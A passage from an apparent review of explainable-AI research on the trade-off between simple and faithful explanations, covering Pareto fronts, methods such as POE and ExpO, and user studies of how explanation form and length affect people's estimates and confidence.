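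A designer should therefore report the largest gaps as well as the average. Even the 95th percentile might miss the five bad explanations in this example. Traces allow a better remedy, because training fits each one separately and the designer can compute its gap. If a trace's gap is over the limit, the designer can lower the weights for that trace or add a step, and leave the other traces as they are.

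### When the inputs are uncertain

All of this assumes that the facts about a case are right. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied explanations of cases with noisy measurements. They added a penalty to LIME that shrinks the weight of a feature in proportion to its uncertainty:

λ Σ (σ_d w_d)²

σ_d is the standard deviation of the error in feature d. In one of their examples, about the quality of a wine, an uncertain alcohol reading had its attribution reduced from +2.5 to +1.3, and other features took up part of the difference.

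To judge such an explanation, they average its squared error over simulated noisy readings x + e of the same case. If the errors are independent and average zero, this expected error for a linear explanation is

E[(f(x) − g(x + e))²] = (f(x) − g(x))² + Σ w_d² σ_d²

Raising λ tends to increase the first part and reduce the second, so the best λ can lie between the extremes. Suppose an explanation reproduces a prediction of 8 by multiplying a reading of 2 by a weight of 4, and the reading has a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is 0 + 16 × 0.25 = 4. With a weight of 3.8 it falls to 0.16 + 3.61 = 3.77, and with a weight of 3 it rises to 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. A designer can therefore choose λ by minimising the expected error over simulated cases. Wang and colleagues suggest either doing this or letting users choose λ to suit themselves.

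A test of the method used 1,599 red wines, with noise added to two of five measurements. The penalty reduced the expected error and made the attributions more stable. It was more likely to help where the original explanation was poor.

This measure depends only on the output, so it has the weakness that Rudin pointed out in the COMPAS case. Even if the model relies heavily on alcohol, an explanation that moves the attribution to other features can score better on noisy data.

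### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Before setting the weights, a designer can plot the Pareto front, the set of explanations that can't improve in either simplicity or faithfulness without getting worse in the other. The plot shows all the worthwhile options. Zhang and colleagues draw a Pareto front through their four kinds of explanation, but only as an illustration, and the positions on it aren't measured.

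Sweeping λ can miss parts of the front, although it seems to be an easy way to trace it.

| Trace | Adjustments | Unfaithfulness | Total at λ = $2,000 | Total at λ = $4,000 | Total at λ = $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 | $32,000 |
| B | 4 | $14,000 | $22,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 |
| C | 6 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $28,000 | $40,000 |

All three are on the front, since each is either simpler or more faithful than each of the others. But no value of λ makes B the best choice, because B beats A only if λ is below $3,000 per adjustment and beats C only if λ is above $5,000. A designer who instead set a limit of $15,000 would choose B.

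On a plot of unfaithfulness against adjustments, points with the same total lie on a straight line. Minimising the total moves that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the front. It can end at A or C but not at B, because B lies above the line between them. This can happen when adjustments help only in combination, so that the third and fourth achieve little until the fifth and sixth are made.

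Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with a limit on sin x. Since cos² x + sin² x = 1, the possible trade-offs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. The weighted sum cos x + c sin x is therefore lowest at one end of the range, at π/2 for c below 1 and at 0 for c above 1. If sin x is limited to 0.6, the lowest possible cos x is 0.8, but no value of c produces this compromise. The method that adjusts the weight found the right answer at every limit they tested, though only after they damped its updates.

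The problem doesn't arise when the loss and the penalties are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on their graphs never passes below the graph. Gradient matching with an L1 penalty is convex in the explanation's weights, so a sweep of λ reaches every trade-off between the squared error and the total size of the weights. The loss for a trace isn't convex in general, because the trace's intermediate houses move along the model's curves and disjointness is a count. It is unknown whether the front for real traces has large dents, but limits work either way.

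Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and select from a population of candidates, are another way to find the front. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers use them partly because they can explore non-convex fronts. They scale poorly to large neural networks, so researchers mostly use weighted sums there. Explanations of house prices are small enough for either method. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package, describes an evolutionary method that returns a whole Pareto set of counterfactual cases, so the user weighs the objectives afterwards.

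### Property Optimized Explanations

Tadesse and colleagues tested how well different methods cover the front for feature attributions. Their own method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), directly minimises a weighted sum of losses such as unfaithfulness, complexity and lack of robustness. If the designer knows all the cases in advance, POE computes their explanations together. If cases arrive one at a time, it uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for estimating a function from examples, to keep explanations for new cases consistent with earlier ones.

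The test compared POE with four other methods. LIME and SmoothGrad have a setting δ for how far their altered inputs spread around each case. AGG takes a weighted average of existing explanations, in this test three from LIME and three from SmoothGrad. MOFAE looks for many points on the front using a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates explanations.

The main tests used eight simple functions of three inputs, each between −5 and 5. They included sums of cubes (with and without interactions), sums of sines and sums of exponentials. For most of the functions, POE was the only method to cover the whole trade-off front between faithfulness and robustness.

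SmoothGrad's failures are easy to calculate for three of these functions. The table shows its average gradient for one input when the alterations are normally distributed with standard deviation δ.

| Function | Gradient | SmoothGrad's average | Effect of raising δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Less faithful, equally robust |
| eˣ | eˣ | exp(δ²/2) · eˣ | Less faithful, less robust |
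| sin x | cos x | exp(−δ²/2) · cos x | Less faithful, more robust |

For the cubic function, SmoothGrad adds the same constant to every explanation, which makes the explanations wrong without making them more alike. For the exponential function, it multiplies the differences between explanations, so both properties get worse. Tadesse and colleagues found both patterns in their results. The sine is the only function for which δ works as a designer would probably expect.

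AGG lets the designer set the weights, but it can only mix the explanations it starts with. On the cubic function, the starting explanations were poor, and so was the mixture. MOFAE often found good explanations, but they were scattered at random along the front and left parts of it empty. On the cubic function with interactions, some were not on the front. Adding complexity as a third property made MOFAE's coverage of the front worse.

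POE was also fast on these small problems, taking less than 0.01 seconds per setting, compared with 0.13 seconds for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. Like AGG and MOFAE, it slows down considerably with larger inputs such as images.

The comparison favours POE because it scores the methods on the same losses that POE minimises. Those losses are convex, so a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front. The results are good evidence that designers should optimise directly for a property they want instead of adjusting a setting that might affect it, but weaker evidence that weights would work as well for traces.

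Tadesse and colleagues call their weights transparent and intuitive, while Ramirez and colleagues say that a weight has no meaning on its own. Both are partly right. In POE, a higher weight on robustness reliably gives more robust explanations, but the designer can't tell from the weight how faithful they will be. The weight can also change what a reader learns. On the cubic function, explanations with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 agreed on the most important feature only about 78% of the time. A designer could use POE to trace the front and then pick the simplest explanation within a limit on unfaithfulness.

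### Training the model to be easier to explain

So far the model has stayed fixed. If its curves are too jagged for any simple explanation to follow, a designer who controls the training can change the model. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced an early method for this called ExpO. It adds a penalty to the model's own training loss:

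(1/N) Σ [prediction loss on case n + γ · R(f, xₙ)]

To calculate R for a case, the algorithm generates several nearby cases, gets the model's predictions for them, and fits the best linear formula to those predictions. R is the mean squared difference between the formula's outputs and the model's predictions. Training then favours models that a linear formula can match locally, and γ sets how strongly.

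The team tested ExpO on seven regression datasets. They standardised the inputs and outcomes, so an error of 1 equals the variance of the outcome. The table shows averages on test data for four datasets, with LIME as the explanation.

| Dataset | Model's squared error, normal | Model's squared error, ExpO | Explanation's unfaithfulness, normal | Explanation's unfaithfulness, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
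| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Crime in communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Release year of songs | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

The explanations became much more faithful, and the models stayed about as accurate or improved slightly. For house prices, the typical gap between explanation and model fell from about 0.37 to 0.24 standard deviations of the price. That is still large, so ExpO makes the trade-off easier but doesn't remove the need for a limit.

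Plumb and colleagues also asked 60 people to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one unnamed feature at a time, guided by the explanations. They excluded six people, and the other 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these participants, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 chose the normal model's and 15 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the normal model liked its unpredictable jumps, which sometimes reached the target price by luck.

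A similar penalty could lower the earlier bound of Mh²/8 on the error of a straight stretch of a trace. Halving M, the fastest rate at which the model's slope changes, halves the bound, or allows steps about 40% longer for the same bound. But ExpO penalises bends around each training case, and a trace may pass through houses far from any of them, so a designer would probably need to apply the penalty along the paths between Comparables and Subjects.

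Later methods penalise other properties during training. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to rely less on uncertain measurements, and compared this approach with penalising only the explanation. The two gave similar attributions, but only the retrained network became more accurate and more stable on noisy inputs, because a penalty on the explanation doesn't change the model's behaviour. Training penalties don't always work, as Saadallah found in 2025 when trying to make attributions more stable.

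Retraining also produces a different model. Retraining can make future predictions easier to explain, but a borrower who was refused a loan based on the old model still needs an explanation of that model.

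## Whether simpler explanations help people decide

Giving up some faithfulness for simplicity makes sense only if people use the simpler explanation better. Zhang and colleagues looked into this in three studies. They watched 25 students use the team's explanations, ran an online experiment with 330 people, and interviewed five property professionals.

### What the students used and ignored

The students studied a range of subjects, including computer science, law and medicine. Each tried two or three of the four kinds of explanation: averaged Comparables, linear regression, linear adjustments and traces. They thought aloud as they estimated house prices, salaries or the energy use of buildings.

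Some students simplified the explanations themselves. When they saw averaged Comparables, they used only the closest one or two. The regression formula suited students with technical backgrounds, but others found its factors unintuitive. With linear adjustments, one student checked only that each amount had a sensible sign, then accepted the final price.

One student liked the traces because there were "fewer things to look at each step". Another had distrusted a linear adjustment of 1,500 square feet on a 3,000-square-foot house, and noticed that the traces had no such jumps. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for evenness, but dividing the change into steps, even unevenly, may have been enough to produce the same reactions.

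Three students found the full display overwhelming. Most students left the intermediate steps hidden but were glad to have them available. One checked the steps in a few practice cases, found them convincing, and then felt too lazy to open them again. Skipping the steps saves effort, but a reader who stops checking will miss badly wrong steps in later cases.

### Better estimates in the main study

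In the online experiment, each participant saw one kind of explanation, for either house prices or salaries, with one to four Comparables per case. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the actual value. Zhang and colleagues took the middle of the range as the person's estimate and its width as a sign of confidence. They also treated the range as a bell curve and measured the curve's height at the actual value, a measure they call correctness probability density.

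In the results table, F compares the variation between groups with the variation expected by chance. The team counted a result as significant only if p was at most .005.

| Measure | Effect of explanation type | Traces compared with the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the estimate | F = 24.2, p < .0001 | Smaller, p < .0001 |
| Width of the range | F = 4.8, p = .0030 | Narrower, p = .0008 |
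| Height of the curve at the actual value | F = 8.7, p < .0001 | Greater, p < .0001 |

The other three types did not differ significantly from one another. This is a little surprising because linear adjustments were more faithful than plain averages in the team's tests without people. A gain in faithfulness may have to be fairly large before it helps people. The team analysed the logarithms of the errors and widths, so it is hard to say by how many dollars a trace reduces them.

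Ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly either. The paper's summary table lists traces as more helpful, but the effect of explanation type on helpfulness ratings (p = .0412) did not meet the paper's significance threshold.

Some indirect evidence suggests that too many Comparables can overload people. People's errors fell when they had two Comparables instead of one (p < .0001), but rose again when they had four instead of three (p = .0014). In the tests without people, the calculated house price estimates kept improving up to eight Comparables. The fourth Comparable therefore probably made people's own estimates worse even though it improved the calculated estimate they saw on the screen.

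Participants had to estimate the actual price or salary, not the model's prediction. The interface showed them the model's prediction and an estimate calculated from the Comparables. Since the trace's estimate was the most accurate of the four, a participant could have done well by copying it and ignoring the steps. Testing whether the steps themselves help would require a group that sees the trace's estimate without them.

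### What the professionals accepted

The five professionals had three to seven years of valuation experience. They saw predictions without an explanation, with linear adjustments, with a full trace, and with four versions of the trace that each lacked one constraint.

They liked sparsity and disjointness but distrusted large adjustments. One of them took a large adjustment as a sign that the Comparable was too different from the Subject. Reversals in the price didn't bother them, because real adjustments go up as well as down.

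They disagreed about the hypothetical houses in the trace. One, who often struggles to find enough Comparables, wanted to use these houses as extra references. Another objected that they have no market price and could add uncertainty. The objection seems right, because their prices come from an approximation of the model and so can't provide an independent check on it.

People saw traces with a constraint removed only in these interviews, which measured preferences rather than accuracy. The main study measured accuracy but compared whole types of explanation. A trace differs from a linear adjustment in that it follows the model's curve, shows intermediate cases and is shaped by four penalties, so the results don't show whether any one constraint caused the improvement. Some of the penalties may even have made people's estimates worse.

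The main study also did not measure cognitive load directly. The ease-of-use ratings come closest, but a person can find a table easy to use after skipping most of it. A better experiment would give each group either the full trace or one of the reduced versions, then compare the groups' errors, reading times and ratings of effort. The COGAM study did something similar for charts.

### Two features or eight

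*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested simplicity more directly. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three, some people had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, some could see the formula and others saw only the model's predictions. For ordinary apartments, both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

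In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and no formula (p = .5). Most people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the country, gave the same results.

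The third experiment asked people for their own estimate before they saw the model's. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway towards the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. Again, the short visible formula made no significant difference (p = .205).

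People who saw a formula were also worse at catching a mistake that both models make. The models add $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so they greatly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake.

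Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that reading the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, seeing the formula did as much harm as before, but among participants who were warned, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't. Seeing the formula also did no harm in the third experiment, perhaps because participants had looked at each apartment and priced it before they saw the model.

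The results do support simplicity in one respect. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, at following the model and at estimating prices. The team made this comparison after seeing the data, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. A long explanation can apparently be worse than none, which is a good reason to hide a trace's steps until the reader asks for them.

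Both formulas were exactly faithful because they were the models themselves. The experiments therefore show how simplicity helps people when it doesn't reduce faithfulness, and the benefit was mostly limited to predicting the model's output.

### The task changes what helps

An auditor may need a more faithful explanation than a home buyer does. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with four kinds of feature attribution in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. One kind was as faithful as possible. The other three were as faithful as they could be while also being sparse, robust (similar for similar cases), or both.

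The team first simulated readers using small decision trees, which learned each task from ten examples. It then tested the simulations' predictions about real people on 156 participants, who each answered 30 questions about the health of imaginary aliens. About ten people saw each kind of explanation in each task.

| Task | Best explanation for simulated readers | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
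| Spot the use of a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful was better than each of the others |
| Predict the effect of a change | Robust | Robust was clearly better only than sparse |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful was better than sparse and robust combined |
| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

The first row gives the strongest evidence. In that task, the function often depended only slightly on the forbidden feature. A sparse explanation could give the feature a weight of zero, and readers would wrongly conclude that the function ignored it. An L1 penalty could hide a model's dependence on a prohibited attribute from an auditor in the same way.

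Time pressure was meant to imitate a reader with a limited cognitive budget, or little attention to spare. In the simulation, such a reader could multiply and add only the two largest attributions. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that sparsity matters more under time pressure, and suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagreed about its value. But the evidence comes from the better-scoring half of the participants, about five people per condition. Among all participants, there was no significant difference.

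The experiment also can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the function being explained, because the three main tasks each used a different function when real people did them. In the output-prediction task, a sparse explanation could be completely faithful to the function. With a different function, a sparse explanation might have done much worse at the same task.

According to Nofshin and colleagues, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza et al., 2013) suggests that people may need explanations that are both faithful and simple to form a good mental model of a system. If so, shortening an explanation stops helping once it removes something the reader needs.

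### Simulating the reader

Testing every combination of constraint and task on people would be very expensive. Two recent projects try to reduce that cost by modelling how people reason with explanations. Both are by the same three researchers, one of whom, Brian Lim, also worked on Comparables XAI, COGAM and the alien study. Much of the evidence in this area is therefore not independent.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first watched 24 students use two kinds of explanation, a list of weights and a decision tree. Some students multiplied each weight by its attribute's value and added up the results, often skipping the small terms. Others avoided the arithmetic and judged by eye whether the important attributes were high or low.

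The team then ran an experiment with 340 people, who predicted a model's classifications of wines or mushrooms. Some saw a simple explanation (three weights or a tree two levels deep), and others saw a more complex one (six weights or a tree three levels deep). The researchers chose cases so that every explanation agreed with the model 90% of the time. The simpler explanations did not significantly change how accurately people predicted the model's classifications.

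Simpler explanations could still be useful despite this result. The longer ones had only three extra weights, which is a small burden, and the study did not test whether people read the shorter ones faster. Still, the shorter explanations were no less faithful on the cases shown, so the test was favourable to them.

The form of the explanation mattered more than its length. For mushrooms, people were right 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 65.6% when they could see the weights. For wines, people working from memory were right 72.3% of the time after learning from weights and 63.9% after learning from a tree, probably because the wines' attributes have more linear effects. A designer might therefore do better to match the form of the explanation to the shape of the model than to remove a few more features.

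CoXAM, the team's cognitive model, assumes that readers weigh accuracy against time. A simulated reader prefers the strategy s with the highest value of

V(s) = P(correct) − γ · E[time]

Here γ is how much accuracy the reader will give up to save one second, so it plays roughly the same role for the reader as λ does for the designer. If γ is 0.01, the reader will accept a strategy that is two seconds faster as long as it lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. In simulations, a higher γ made readers look at fewer attributes.

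CoXAM's accuracy was close to people's across 12 conditions, with a correlation of .91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. It offers a plausible explanation for why shortening the list of weights made so little difference. If people already ignore some of the six weights, removing three saves them little effort. A designer can still choose which weights to remove based on faithfulness, while a reader in a hurry may skip the wrong ones.

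Reversing the model's prediction by changing one attribute was much harder for the same participants. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from weights or reading them, and 26.8% with a tree. This was partly because they had to work backwards and partly because of inaccurate explanations. In the simulations, people did better when they changed an attribute by more than the explanation required, which suggests that its threshold was often in the wrong place. An explanation can agree with a model on 90% of cases and still predict poorly how a change will affect the model's output.

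### When fewer symbols make reading harder

The other project, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), studied a different way to simplify. Its 335 participants predicted a model's decisions from five attributes. One group saw attributions for and against the decision, another saw only importance scores, which leave out any evidence against it, and a third saw no explanation.

Both kinds of explanation helped people learn, even when they later had to predict without the explanations. While the explanations were on screen, people did slightly better with the attributions than with the importance scores.

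To find out why, the team fitted several possible strategies to each person's answers. With attributions, everyone whose answers followed a recognisable strategy seemed to add up the bars. With importance scores, only 37–39% did so, and they had to guess the direction of each effect. Another 22–35% seemed to ignore the scores. Leaving out the negative attributions simplified the display but removed information people needed to interpret it.

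Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used their model to simulate displays with one to nine attributes. As the number of attributes grew, the simulated readers became less accurate without an explanation and more accurate with attributions. The team presents this as a hypothesis for later experiments. The caution is justified, because the simulated reader adds up attributions without getting tired or losing count. An extra attribute therefore adds information without making the task harder, which rules out the kind of overload that people seem to have had with the eight-feature formula.

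Another weakness is that the model did not fit best on every measure. It assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning methods did. But on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, an ordinary neural network scored 21.3 against the model's 25.7 for people who saw attributions.

### Confidence that the explanation hasn't earned

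A short explanation can seem convincing because it leaves out the complications. If it is also unfaithful, people may become more confident without judging any better.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide only weak support for the worry that simplicity raises confidence, and the formulas they tested were faithful to the model. In their first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-feature model without a formula (p < .001). They were more confident even though the predictions were the same and both groups followed them equally closely. In the second experiment, with 750 people, confidence did not differ significantly (p = .303).

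In the alien study, sparse explanations misled people about the forbidden feature, but the study did not measure how confident people were. At least one participant noticed that something was wrong, because the explanation gave the feature no weight even in training examples where the correct answer was that the doctor had used it. Only four participants doubted an explanation in this way, and they had first seen examples with correct answers, which a home buyer usually doesn't have.

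People can also catch an explanation that conflicts with what they know. One of the students who worked with Zhang and colleagues rejected a salary formula that weighted education heavily for someone with 25 years of work experience. This check fails when the explanation is wrong but plausible, such as one that overstates the value of a larger living area by half.

Traces carry a particular risk because their adjusted prices for a house can agree closely and still be wrong. One student said that the small difference between the adjusted prices "gives me greater confidence". In the main study, people treated this agreement as a sign of accuracy and gave narrower ranges when the adjusted prices were closer together.

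The lower errors with traces justify some of this confidence, but the study can't show how much. Its third measure, the height of the bell curve, has a flaw that matters here. Suppose someone's errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the ranges they give imply a standard deviation of σ. The average height of the curve at the actual value is then

1 / √(2π(s² + σ²))

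The score rewards overconfidence because it is highest when σ is zero, whereas an honest person would set σ equal to s. For example, if s is $50,000, a person who reduced σ from $50,000 to $10,000 would score 39% higher, but their "90%" ranges would contain the actual price only about 26% of the time. Averaging the logarithm of the height would fix this, because that score is highest when σ equals s.

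The bonus payments may have added to the problem, since participants earned 10 pence only when their range was both narrow and correct. Everyone had the same incentive, so it doesn't explain why traces did better, but it makes the ranges a less reliable measure of what people believed. A simple check would be to count, for each type of explanation, how many of the 90% ranges contained the actual value. If the figure were 85% for averages and 60% for traces, the traces would be making people overconfident even though their estimates had improved.

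A direct test of this worry would need four groups of participants, given short or long explanations that are either faithful or unfaithful. Participants would predict the model's output for new houses and say how sure they were. If people given the short, unfaithful explanation were as confident as those given faithful ones but less accurate, designers would have good reason to state beside every explanation how far it departs from the model, and then to test whether readers take that into account.
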